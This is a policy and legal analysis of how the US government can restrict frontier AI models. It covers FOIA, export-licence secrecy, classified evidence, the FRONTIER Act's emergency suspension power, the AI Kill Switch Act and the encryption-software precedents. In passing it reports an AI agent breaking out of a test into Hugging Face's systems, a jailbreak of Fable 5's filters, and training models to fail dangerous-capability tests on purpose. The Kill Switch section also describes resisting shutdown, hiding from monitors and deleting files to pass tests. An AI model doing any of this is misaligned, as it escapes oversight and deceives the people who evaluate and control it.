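FOIA requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies in the Federal Register, and it bars them from using an unpublished rule or policy against a person who had no actual notice of it. The White House would presumably answer that a voluntary framework is not a rule. That answer is fair if a developer can refuse to take part without consequences, but much weaker if refusing makes an export order more likely.

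FOIA also lets anyone request a document, subject to nine exemptions. One protects internal deliberation, but the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that it does not cover an agency's "working law", the policies it has adopted and applies. The framework seems to be working law. The government also invokes the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. State Department* (2013), a federal judge in Washington criticised governance by "secret law" and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely.

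The deliberation exemption is also limited to documents that stay inside the government. In a 2001 case about water rights in Oregon, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to papers that Indian tribes had sent to the Interior Department, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. The White House reviewed the framework with AI companies, which also have an interest in it. The exemption therefore seems a weak basis for withholding the framework, though it probably protects the draft order and the legal advice in it.

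The national security exemption is a better argument for the government, because judges rarely second-guess a decision to classify a document. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, citing the official's remark in August and the disclosure to companies. Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, but the executive order on classification requires a senior official to direct this separately for each document. The exemption applies only if someone did so here, in which case a judge would probably defer.

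Even a victory might come too late to be useful. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for a refusal, even though it had asked the court to speed things up. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that FOIA backlogs reached a record in fiscal 2025 and that a simple request to the Education Department took an average of 171 days. GPT-5.6 went from limited release to full launch in less than a tenth of that time. If Congress wants the public to see the rules while they still matter, it will have to require publication in advance.

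### What export-licence statistics disclose

FOIA is even less help with export licences, because ECRA's confidentiality clause covers applications, decisions on them, requests to classify a product, and information about enforcement. Congressional committees can ask to see these, but members may not normally pass them on. A 2025 statute also requires BIS to report to Congress every year on licence applications involving certain blacklisted companies in China and other countries, including the outcomes. The public gets annual totals for each destination.

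The clause protects the exporter's information, so an exporter can usually publish its own correspondence. The June order against Anthropic became public because the company announced it and Bloomberg obtained the letter. If a developer kept quiet, perhaps because it was still negotiating, the public might never learn of an order against it.

Britain publishes more, including quarterly figures on the licences it has granted, refused and revoked for each destination, with the type of goods and usually their value. It also reports how many standard applications it decided within 20 working days, where its target is 70%, and within 60, where its target is 99%. Its annual report breaks refusals down by legal criterion, such as the risk of diversion to another buyer, but does not name the exporters.

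Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, the European Commission must publish an annual report with the number and value of licences by type of item and destination, and figures on refusals. National authorities grant the licences and send the Commission the data, which slows the report. Figures for 2022 came out in early 2025.

Statistics like these show whether officials meet their deadlines and whether refusals suddenly rise for one country. They would be less useful for frontier models, because so few companies develop them. If the government reported one refusal in a quarter, most people in the industry would know whose model it was, and nobody could tell from a single case whether the government was consistent. A regulator of models would do better to publish each decision with a short explanation, leaving out technical details that could help an attacker. The British approach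 would work well for chips, where BIS handles thousands of applications, and BIS could adopt most of it without exposing any company's customers.

### The applicant: unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it

A company that the government restricts can ask for much more information than the public can. The leading American case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, is a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four small companies that were planning wind farms near a Navy training area in Oregon. In September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them.

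Neither CFIUS nor the president showed Ralls any of the evidence. Ralls sued, and the government replied that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. The D.C. Circuit agreed that it could not review the decision itself, but held that it could decide whether the procedure had been fair. Ralls owned the companies under state law, so the government could not take them without due process. The court held that due process required, at a minimum, notice, "access to the unclassified evidence on which the official actor relied", and an opportunity to rebut that evidence. Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the opinion, also wrote the dissent in Anthropic's case in September.

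The government did not have to show Ralls anything classified, so an agency that classifies nearly all its evidence has to disclose very little. *Ralls* therefore helps an applicant most when some of the government's case is unclassified and wrong. The court did not cancel the sale order on its merits, and the dispute ended in a settlement in 2015.

By this standard, the June order against Anthropic looks deficient. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. An emergency might have justified acting first and disclosing the evidence within days. But Anthropic would have had to show that it had lost a protected interest, and courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Its best argument would probably have been that the order also ended its sales to Americans,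 although the government would answer that Anthropic had chosen to end them.

A company that has seen the reasons for a decision can challenge them, as the case of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi shows. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would soon have barred Americans from investing in it. Once Xiaomi sued, the Pentagon had to defend its reasoning in court. It relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in AI and fast mobile networks, and on a state award its founder had won for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Xiaomi could answer that many companies were investing in the same technologies for consumers, and that about 500 other entrepreneurs had received the award. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing in March 2021, and the Pentagon dropped it in May.

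A mapping company, Luokung, won a similar ruling from the same judge that spring. Later challengers have done less well, partly because Congress had replaced the list with one that has a broader definition. In September 2025, a judge rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons for listing the drone maker DJI, including that the Communist Party controlled it, but upheld the listing on the others. Hesai also lost that year, and later lost its appeal. But after AMEC, which makes chip equipment, sued in 2024, the Pentagon removed it from the list before any ruling.

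These cases suggest that disclosure helps companies challenge careless decisions, like the one on Xiaomi, but helps much less when the statute is broad and officials have several reasons for their decision. DJI lost even though it knew the case against it and refuted part of it.

### The judge: evidence that only one side has seen

An American court can read classified evidence without showing it to the other side. The government files the evidence through a security officer, and the company's lawyers have to guess what they are arguing against. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit relied on such evidence to uphold the revocation of two Saudi pilots' American licences. Aviation officials had called the pilots a security threat and would not tell them why.

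The judge can check that the evidence exists and supports the official's conclusion. But if the evidence is that a model broke into a test network, the developer's engineers would immediately ask whether the network had an outdated password system, or whether a free model could have done the same, and a judge might not think to. In Anthropic's Pentagon case, the company corrected a misunderstanding about how Claude works that Judge Lin might not have noticed on her own.

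The Supreme Court avoided the problem of secret evidence in *TikTok v. Garland*. Congress had passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government defended the law partly with classified filings that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law without relying on those filings, and the Supreme Court did the same in January 2025, saying that it had based its analysis on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, writing that efforts "to inject secret evidence into judicial proceedings present obvious constitutional concerns."

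The Court did not forbid secret evidence, but the government was able to win without it because Congress had built a substantial public record through hearings and published findings. An agency that acts against one model over a weekend will have much less public evidence, so its lawyers will be more tempted to rely on classified evidence.

The Ninth Circuit, which would hear appeals from many AI developers, has required more than *Ralls* does. In a 2012 case about an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, it held that the Treasury should have reduced the unfairness of using classified evidence, for example by giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. The charity still lost because the court found that the error had made no difference.

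European courts are less willing to take an authority's word. *Kadi II* (2013) concerned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because a United Nations committee linked him to al-Qaeda. The EU's Court of Justice held that at least one of the reasons for sanctioning someone must have a solid factual basis. An authority that wants to keep evidence from the person for security reasons must still show it to the Court, which decides whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, the Court can order a summary for the person instead and give the evidence less weight because the person could not answer it. If the secrecy is not justified and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the Court ignores that evidence.

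The Court upheld the cancellation of the freeze on Kadi's assets because the EU authorities could not produce evidence to support the allegations against him. The UN committee had given them little more than a summary of its reasons. The UN had removed Kadi from its list by the time the Court ruled. Since 2016, the General Court, which would hear a developer's challenge under the AI Act, has had a special procedure for security-sensitive evidence that one party may not see.

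In Britain, when a party is excluded from a closed hearing, a special advocate sees the secret evidence and challenges it on the party's behalf. The advocate is a barrister with a security clearance. Parliament introduced the system for deportation cases in 1997 and extended it to civil cases generally in 2013. The advocate can talk freely with the party before seeing the secret material, but afterwards needs permission to discuss the case with them. An advocate for an AI developer could therefore point out that a test looked unconvincing, but would need permission to ask the developer's engineers about it.

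In serious cases, British courts require that the person be given a "gist", an outline of the allegations detailed enough for them to answer. In 2009 the House of Lords required one for terrorism suspects living under severe restrictions on their movement. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not entitled to one. A company that had lost a licence would probably be in a position closer to the officer's. Most of the special advocates told the government in 2011 that closed hearings were inherently unfair.

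Special advocates would still be better than a judge reading the evidence alone, but American courts may not need them for the largest AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both supplied models for classified government systems, so they presumably have cleared employees who could read and understand the evidence. Smaller developers may have nobody with a clearance, and a customer like Legion LegalTech wouldn't either.

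### What has to stay secret

One good reason to classify part of a hacking benchmark is that a developer could otherwise train its model to the test. The usual worry with benchmarks is that models score too high because they have seen the questions, but a developer wants a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. It could train the model to refuse or fail the known tasks while leaving it able to do similar ones.

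A realistic test may also use software flaws that nobody has repaired yet, so if the government published the tasks, it would give attackers a list of targets. The results can be sensitive for the same reason. If the government reported that a model had broken into a certain kind of power-station controller, attackers would know which controller to study.

These reasons justify hiding the questions and some of the results, but not obviously how a developer applies for review, how long the review can take, how officials choose partners, or what law authorises them. In its complaint, Protect Democracy asked for the procedure but not the benchmark. If the seven-page framework contains a few sensitive details, the government could black them out and publish the rest.

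Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide, because a developer could aim just under a limit on hacking ability, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 to fall just under the published limits for chips. But the regulator wants models to be less capable at hacking, so this is a problem only if a model appears less capable than it is. Secret test questions deal with that better than a secret threshold does.

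The government could publish the criteria, keep the test set classified, and give the developer an unclassified summary of its reasons. Driving test candidates similarly know which skills the examiner will assess but not the route. The published criterion might be that a model fails if it can break into an up-to-date company network without human help in at least 10 of 40 attempts. The NSA would choose the networks and keep them secret. After a failed test, the developer might learn that the model succeeded in 14 attempts, that 9 of those relied on getting past its filters, and that testers used a version without a usage limit.

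The developer could use that summary to argue that its usage limit would have stopped most of the attacks, to retrain the filters, or to ask whether the NSA had tested competing models on the same networks. In court, it could show that officials had ignored one of their own criteria. It could not check whether the networks were realistic, so a cleared expert from outside the agency would have to do that. Once companies had repaired the flaws used in an old test, the government could publish that test so that outsiders could judge whether past decisions had been reasonable.

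This arrangement would reduce the government's flexibility somewhat. Officials will sometimes meet a danger that their published criteria do not cover, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in its early years, and they will want to act anyway. A summary can also reveal more than its author intended, especially to a foreign intelligence service that collects several. Officials would have to leave some summaries vague, and a judge would have to decide whether the vagueness was justified.

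## Emergency orders to suspend a model

Publishing criteria and testing a model against them take time, which the government may not have if a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model immediately, on preliminary evidence, for up to 45 days. To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary would have to offer the developer a hearing and issue an order that a court can review. This would correct much of what went wrong in June, but a restriction as short as June's could still end before a judge considered whether it was justified.

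### What the Secretary has to find

The Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

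Those figures are high, but "imminent" covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be years away. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon over three years, the risk is arguably present on the day of release. A Secretary could therefore use the emergency power against dangers that leave plenty of time for an ordinary procedure.

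The bill is also unclear about what happens when other models are equally dangerous. It excludes risks from information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could not have invoked that exclusion by arguing that Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic might have had a stronger argument under the definition of weapons assistance, which covers only help that is "not publicly available" and does not restrict which public sources count. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

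Section 8 applies to every developer above the bill's compute threshold, including those too small to be subject to the bill's main duties. It also covers unreleased models.

### Provisional and final orders

Every restriction begins with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing when serving the order and must promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

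The order must identify the models, describe with "reasonable particularity" the conduct that creates the risk, and state its preliminary basis. It must also set a timeline for compliance and the criteria for lifting the restriction. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must describe how. Lutnick's June 12 letter would probably have failed several of these requirements.

An order can be limited to certain users or purposes, or it can apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could have restricted Fable 5 until its filters blocked the Amazon researchers' technique. The Secretary must lift any part of an order that isn't needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. This should have much the same effect as requiring the least restrictive order that would work, which the bill doesn't explicitly do.

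Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This stops a developer from renaming a suspended model and selling it again. But developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so the order could cover a successor that does not have the suspended model's flaw. For a model with published weights, an order would stop the developer from distributing more copies but would probably not bind people who had already downloaded one.

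To issue a final order, the Secretary must make the full finding of imminent catastrophic risk and explain its factual basis and the main reasons in writing. If the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. This duty does not apply if the Secretary has published no methods, which weakens the incentive to publish them.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against the same use of a model unless the facts have materially changed.

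Violating an order can cost $10 million a day. A wilful violation can also carry a fine and up to 10 years in prison.

### The June restriction under this calendar

Suppose Lutnick had used section 8 against Anthropic on June 12 and had later wanted a final order.

| Day | Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | June 12 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
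| 3 | June 15 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | June 22 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 30 | July 12 | Deadline for the hearing decision, if the developer applied on day 0 |
| 37 | July 19 | The provisional order lapses, if the Secretary decided on day 30 |
| 40 | July 22 | Deadline for the hearing decision, if the developer applied on day 10 |
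| 45 | July 27 | The provisional order lapses at the latest |
| 135 | October 25 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

The provisional order lasts for seven days after the hearing is decided, or until day 45 if that comes sooner, so a decision on day 40 leaves five days. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the restriction ends. This deadline is much better for the applicant than the one for chip licences, which BIS can miss without consequence.

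Requesting a hearing also delays access to the courts, because the developer cannot sue until the Secretary issues a final order. The Secretary can issue that order from day 11 if the developer has not requested a hearing, but otherwise has to wait for the hearing decision. A developer that expects to lose the hearing might reasonably skip it, although nothing would require the Secretary to issue the final order early.

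The real restriction ended on June 30, day 18. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, the Secretary would still have had 12 days left to decide when the restriction ended. There would have been no final order, so no court could have reviewed the evidence. Anthropic could not have sued afterwards either, because a provisional order that ends without a final one is never open to ordinary court review.

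Anthropic would still have been better off. On day 0, it could have asked the Secretary to rescind the order and received an answer by June 26, the day Lutnick actually let Mythos 5 return to selected organisations. Section 8 would have required Lutnick to publish a written explanation of that partial relief.

### The hearing and what becomes public

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it in its rule on immediate shutdown orders, where it is roughly equivalent to probable cause for a search warrant. This standard is modest but reasonable for a temporary measure.

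The developer must receive "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified material. This is more than the unclassified evidence that *Ralls* guarantees. The government would probably argue that the general rules on classified information still apply, so the drafters should say whether a developer's cleared employees can see the classified material.

The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The Secretary may redact them for reasons such as trade secrets and national security, but must publish a justification for each redaction. The publication requirement does not cover provisional orders or refusals to lift an order. The public might never learn of a provisional order that lapsed if the developer did not disclose it.

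Four congressional committees would receive every order within three days, along with any technical assessment and the reasons for skipping notice. The Secretary would also have to tell them within seven days of an order ending, and report twice a year on how the power has been used.

### Court review and the argument from speed

Only the federal district court in Washington could hear a challenge to a final order. It would have to set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible, but would have no deadline for ruling. It would apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, a large improvement for a developer under a final order compared with export orders under ECRA, for which Congress excluded that review.

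A court can normally suspend a measure during a case if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer serious harm. But Section 8 lets the court suspend a final order "only if the court determines" that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this requires the developer to win its case before it can get temporary relief, and the 90 days may be over by then.

While a provisional order is in force, a court may hear only a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could argue that the whole procedure denies due process, but a developer who claims retaliation accepts that the power is valid and objects to the reason for using it. Anthropic's retaliation claim, which succeeded before Judge Lin, might therefore have had to wait for a final order that was never issued.

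A judge could avoid this result by reading "authority" broadly, since no official has authority to punish protected speech. The developer could also cite *Webster v. Doe*, but "no court shall have jurisdiction" is fairly close to the clear language that case requires. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the exception to claims that a particular order violates the Constitution.

According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill will "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". The sponsors would probably defend the limits on review by citing the need to act quickly. A judge with a few hours to read the papers could put a dangerous model back online, while a developer suspended by mistake loses at most 45 days of sales before it gets a hearing and a route to court. The Supreme Court accepted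 a similar delay in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which a suspended bank president could wait up to 90 days for a decision after requesting a hearing. But a grand jury had already indicted him, whereas nobody outside the Commerce Department would have examined the case against a developer.

The need for speed is a good reason to let an order take effect before a hearing, but it does little to justify 45 days without independent review. Aviation law shows that review can be fast. If the Federal Aviation Administration immediately suspends an airline's or pilot's certificate, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The suspension stays in effect during the review, but the board must rule within five days and can pause it.

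### One decision-maker and unlimited renewals

The Secretary issues the provisional order, decides the hearing, makes the final finding and rules on requests to lift the order. A hearing officer may conduct the hearing, but the Secretary chooses that officer. A new Under Secretary for AI Security, the bill's expert official, would write the Act's rules and receive incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult them, but can ignore their advice.

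The Secretary who suspends a model can probably also lawfully decide the hearing on that suspension. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency can both investigate and decide a case without violating due process, unless there is other evidence of bias. But a Secretary who has just told Congress that a model could kill people will find it hard to announce a month later that it could not. Letting an independent panel decide the hearing would reduce this problem and need not take longer.

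The bill also sets no limit on renewals. A final order issued on day 45 and renewed three times would last until day 405. Each renewal requires a new finding and can be challenged in court, so the Secretary could not let a restriction continue by default. But the standard is the same for every renewal, and a court might still be considering the first order when the Secretary renews it a second time. Congress could require a court's approval after the first renewal, for example, when the situation is less of an emergency.

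### The exclusivity clause

Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. A restriction imposed in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the Washington district court to block it immediately.

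Whether this clause would have stopped the June order depends on why the government issued it. Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military-intelligence use, which is not obviously a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic could have pointed to David Sacks's remark about a "cyber weapon" as evidence of the real reason. The clause covers an action based "in whole or in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so it could still apply if the government had a second reason, but the court would have to establish the government's motive.

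The clause perversely requires section 8's hearing and expiry dates only when an official says that a model could cause a catastrophe. An official who claims a more modest danger can still try an export letter, which has neither. A better clause would cover any order to suspend a model on safety or national security grounds, whatever the size of the danger.

The clause is also broad enough to cover informal pressure, because it applies to "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model's deployment. The request that led OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 might qualify if officials made it because they feared a catastrophe. But the clause would only make the request unenforceable, and requests are already unenforceable.

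### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a different emergency power in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, also cites the June order, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

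The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, cut off users and suspend risky accounts. This is the less controversial part, since a developer needs to be able to switch off its own product even if no law requires it. The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use those abilities after a "covered incident". The Secretary would act through the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

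The bill requires a covered incident to have already happened, whereas section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the government act on a prediction, but the incident can be much less serious. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, but also interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and any "loss-of-control scenario". Such a scenario includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum harm required. Read literally, this could cover a coding agent that deletes files to make a test pass. However, the order must be proportionate to the incident, which would rule out a full shutdown in that case.

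The bill might not have covered either of the events cited in its press release. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to companies that offer the system to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the OpenAI breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could reply that a test stops being structured testing when the system leaves the controlled environment, but the model would still have been unreleased. In the other event, in June, the worry was that people would misuse Fable 5. The model had not resisted shutdown or caused deaths, and the jailbreak came from researchers testing it.

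Open-weight models are outside the bill as it stands, according to remarks by Lieu that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished.

Homeland Security would not have to give notice before issuing an order, and the order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. Aviation has the same time limits, but they are useful there because a separate agency reviews the emergency order.

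The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and the Kill Switch Act appears to let it do so on the first day. The bill doesn't restrict the court's usual power to suspend an order during a case. On this point it protects a developer better than the FRONTIER Act does. If Homeland Security had issued the June order under this bill, Anthropic could have asked the court to suspend it that weekend, although the court might well have refused.

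Under the bill's text, most violations carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum is $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, such as defying a shutdown order, and the company must first have notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill has no criminal penalties. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported penalties of up to $20 million "per violation", while another press account, on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, gave a maximum of $20 million a day.

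### Where the bills stand

Both bills were still pending in the House in late November. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and also to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, its lead Democratic sponsor, published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She had not released new bill text, so the emergency provisions could still change.

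The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is before the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when both bills will expire. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, Broadband Breakfast reported, so he will help set the House's agenda when his party takes control in January. He could then reintroduce the bill from a stronger position.

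Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed a rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, in September. He tried to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can stop, and the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee later unveiled her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

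## Licensing and free speech: encryption software and AI models

Both emergency bills would let officials stop a model before a court reviews their reasons. American law often allows this for dangerous products but rarely for speech. A rule requiring permission to speak is called a prior restraint, and courts presume that it violates the First Amendment. A model licence is a prior restraint only if releasing or using a model counts as speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided. The closest precedent is the 1990s dispute over encryption software, when the government required licences to publish computer code, then changed its rules before the courts had settled whether it could require them.

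### What the courts demand of a licence to speak

Maryland used to make cinemas submit every film to a board of censors. An exhibitor in Baltimore showed one without submitting it, and the state prosecuted him even though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Court still allowed states to license films, but only under strict conditions. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Until the court rules, the censor may only preserve the status quo, for as short a time as possible, and the court must rule promptly.

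Maryland had left it to exhibitors to challenge the censorship board's decisions in court. In the one reported case that gave a timeline, it took six months to get a film cleared on appeal. The state's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, which suggests that the board was banning too much. But the US Supreme Court recognised that a single film might not be worth a long lawsuit. After the ruling, all but one of the remaining states that censored films stopped within two years, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*. Maryland rewrote its law and continued censoring films until 1981.

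Courts also require definite standards. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks whenever he thought refusal was in the public interest. With a standard that loose, a judge cannot tell whether an official refused a permit because of the rack or because of what the newspaper printed.

The conditions are milder when officials do not judge content. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), a Colorado city required adult bookshops to have a licence. The city had to refuse one in eight listed situations, such as unpaid taxes or a recent criminal conviction, and had about 40 days to decide. The Court still required a prompt ruling from a judge, but held that ordinary court procedures were enough because the criteria were objective and unrelated to what the books said.

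*Littleton* is the better comparison for a model licence that depends on whether the developer has secured its servers and hired an auditor. *Freedman* is closer if the licence depends on whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent, because an official is then judging what the model writes.

### Encryption software as a munition

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department controlled this software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and body armour, because foreign governments and terrorists could use it to hide their communications from American intelligence.

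In 1994 Philip Karn, a software engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code (the text programmers write) of several encryption programs. The department said he could export the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition.

Karn lost his lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). The judge held that Congress had barred Karn from arguing that the classification was arbitrary, but not from raising constitutional claims. The judge assumed that the code was speech but upheld the control because the government cared about what the code did, not the ideas in it. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same code from the book or the internet, but the judge called this a disagreement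 with the President's foreign policy and refused to consider it.

Daniel Bernstein had more success in California. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function, a common tool the government did not restrict, into an encryption system. The code filled less than four printed pages, and he wrote it partly to show that the licensing rules were absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence even for his academic paper about Snuffle, and dropped that position only after he sued in 1995. In 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

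By then President Clinton had moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. His *Executive Order 13026* specified that the government controlled such software for its "functional capacity" and not for any "informational value". Its drafters presumably chose this wording with the lawsuits in mind, but Patel ruled against the Commerce rules too in 1997.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the district judge's ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer. Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could cancel constitutional protection.

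She then examined the licensing procedure. Commerce could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and there were no more specific criteria. As in chip licensing today, neither the President nor the official hearing an appeal had a firm deadline, and no court could review a refusal. BIS can still license chips in much the same way because nobody seriously argues that shipping a chip is speech.

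In his dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson wrote that most people want encryption code in order to encrypt things and have no interest in reading it. He thought exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech, though he would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him.

### How the government avoided a final ruling

On September 30, 1999, less than five months after Fletcher's opinion, the court's active judges withdrew it and voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place because the Commerce Department changed the rules first.

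The US government had been loosening its export controls on encryption since 1996. That year it began to let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The previous limit was generally 40 bits, which allows 65,536 times fewer possible keys. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days, and the government dropped the key-recovery condition for products of that strength. In January 2000 it allowed the export of most commercial products of any strength after a single technical review. It also let people publish encryption source code online without waiting for permission, as long as they notified the government.

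The Sixth Circuit decided *Junger v. Daley* (2000) three months later. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce had told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but might need one for the electronic version. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that the code's function matters when a judge weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harms it cited were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rules would reduce them. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to consider the new rules.

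Bernstein's case also went back to the trial court. A government lawyer assured Patel that Commerce would not enforce several parts of the new rules, and in 2003 she dismissed the case without deciding whether they were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her as saying that he could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". After eight years of litigation, he was free to publish, but the case left no binding appeals ruling for others to rely on.

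*Junger* is still binding in the four states the Sixth Circuit covers. The court held that source code is speech, but did not settle whether national security can justify requiring a licence to publish it. Neither appeals court decided whether machine-readable object code gets the same protection.

### Source code and weights

Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use to train and run models, because engineers write them as readable text and discuss them with one another. *Junger* supports this conclusion. They also suggest that a company's code may get less protection than a professor's. That suggestion is less convincing, since newspapers keep their protection when they are sold for profit.

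The government can sometimes restrict code even when it is protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law was aimed at what the program did. Congress had written that ban itself, however, and a court could uphold a ban like this and still object to an official deciding case by case who may publish.

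Mark and Scher think model weights differ from source code because training produces weights automatically, nobody discusses a trillion parameters one by one, and weights instruct a machine rather than inform a reader. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*.

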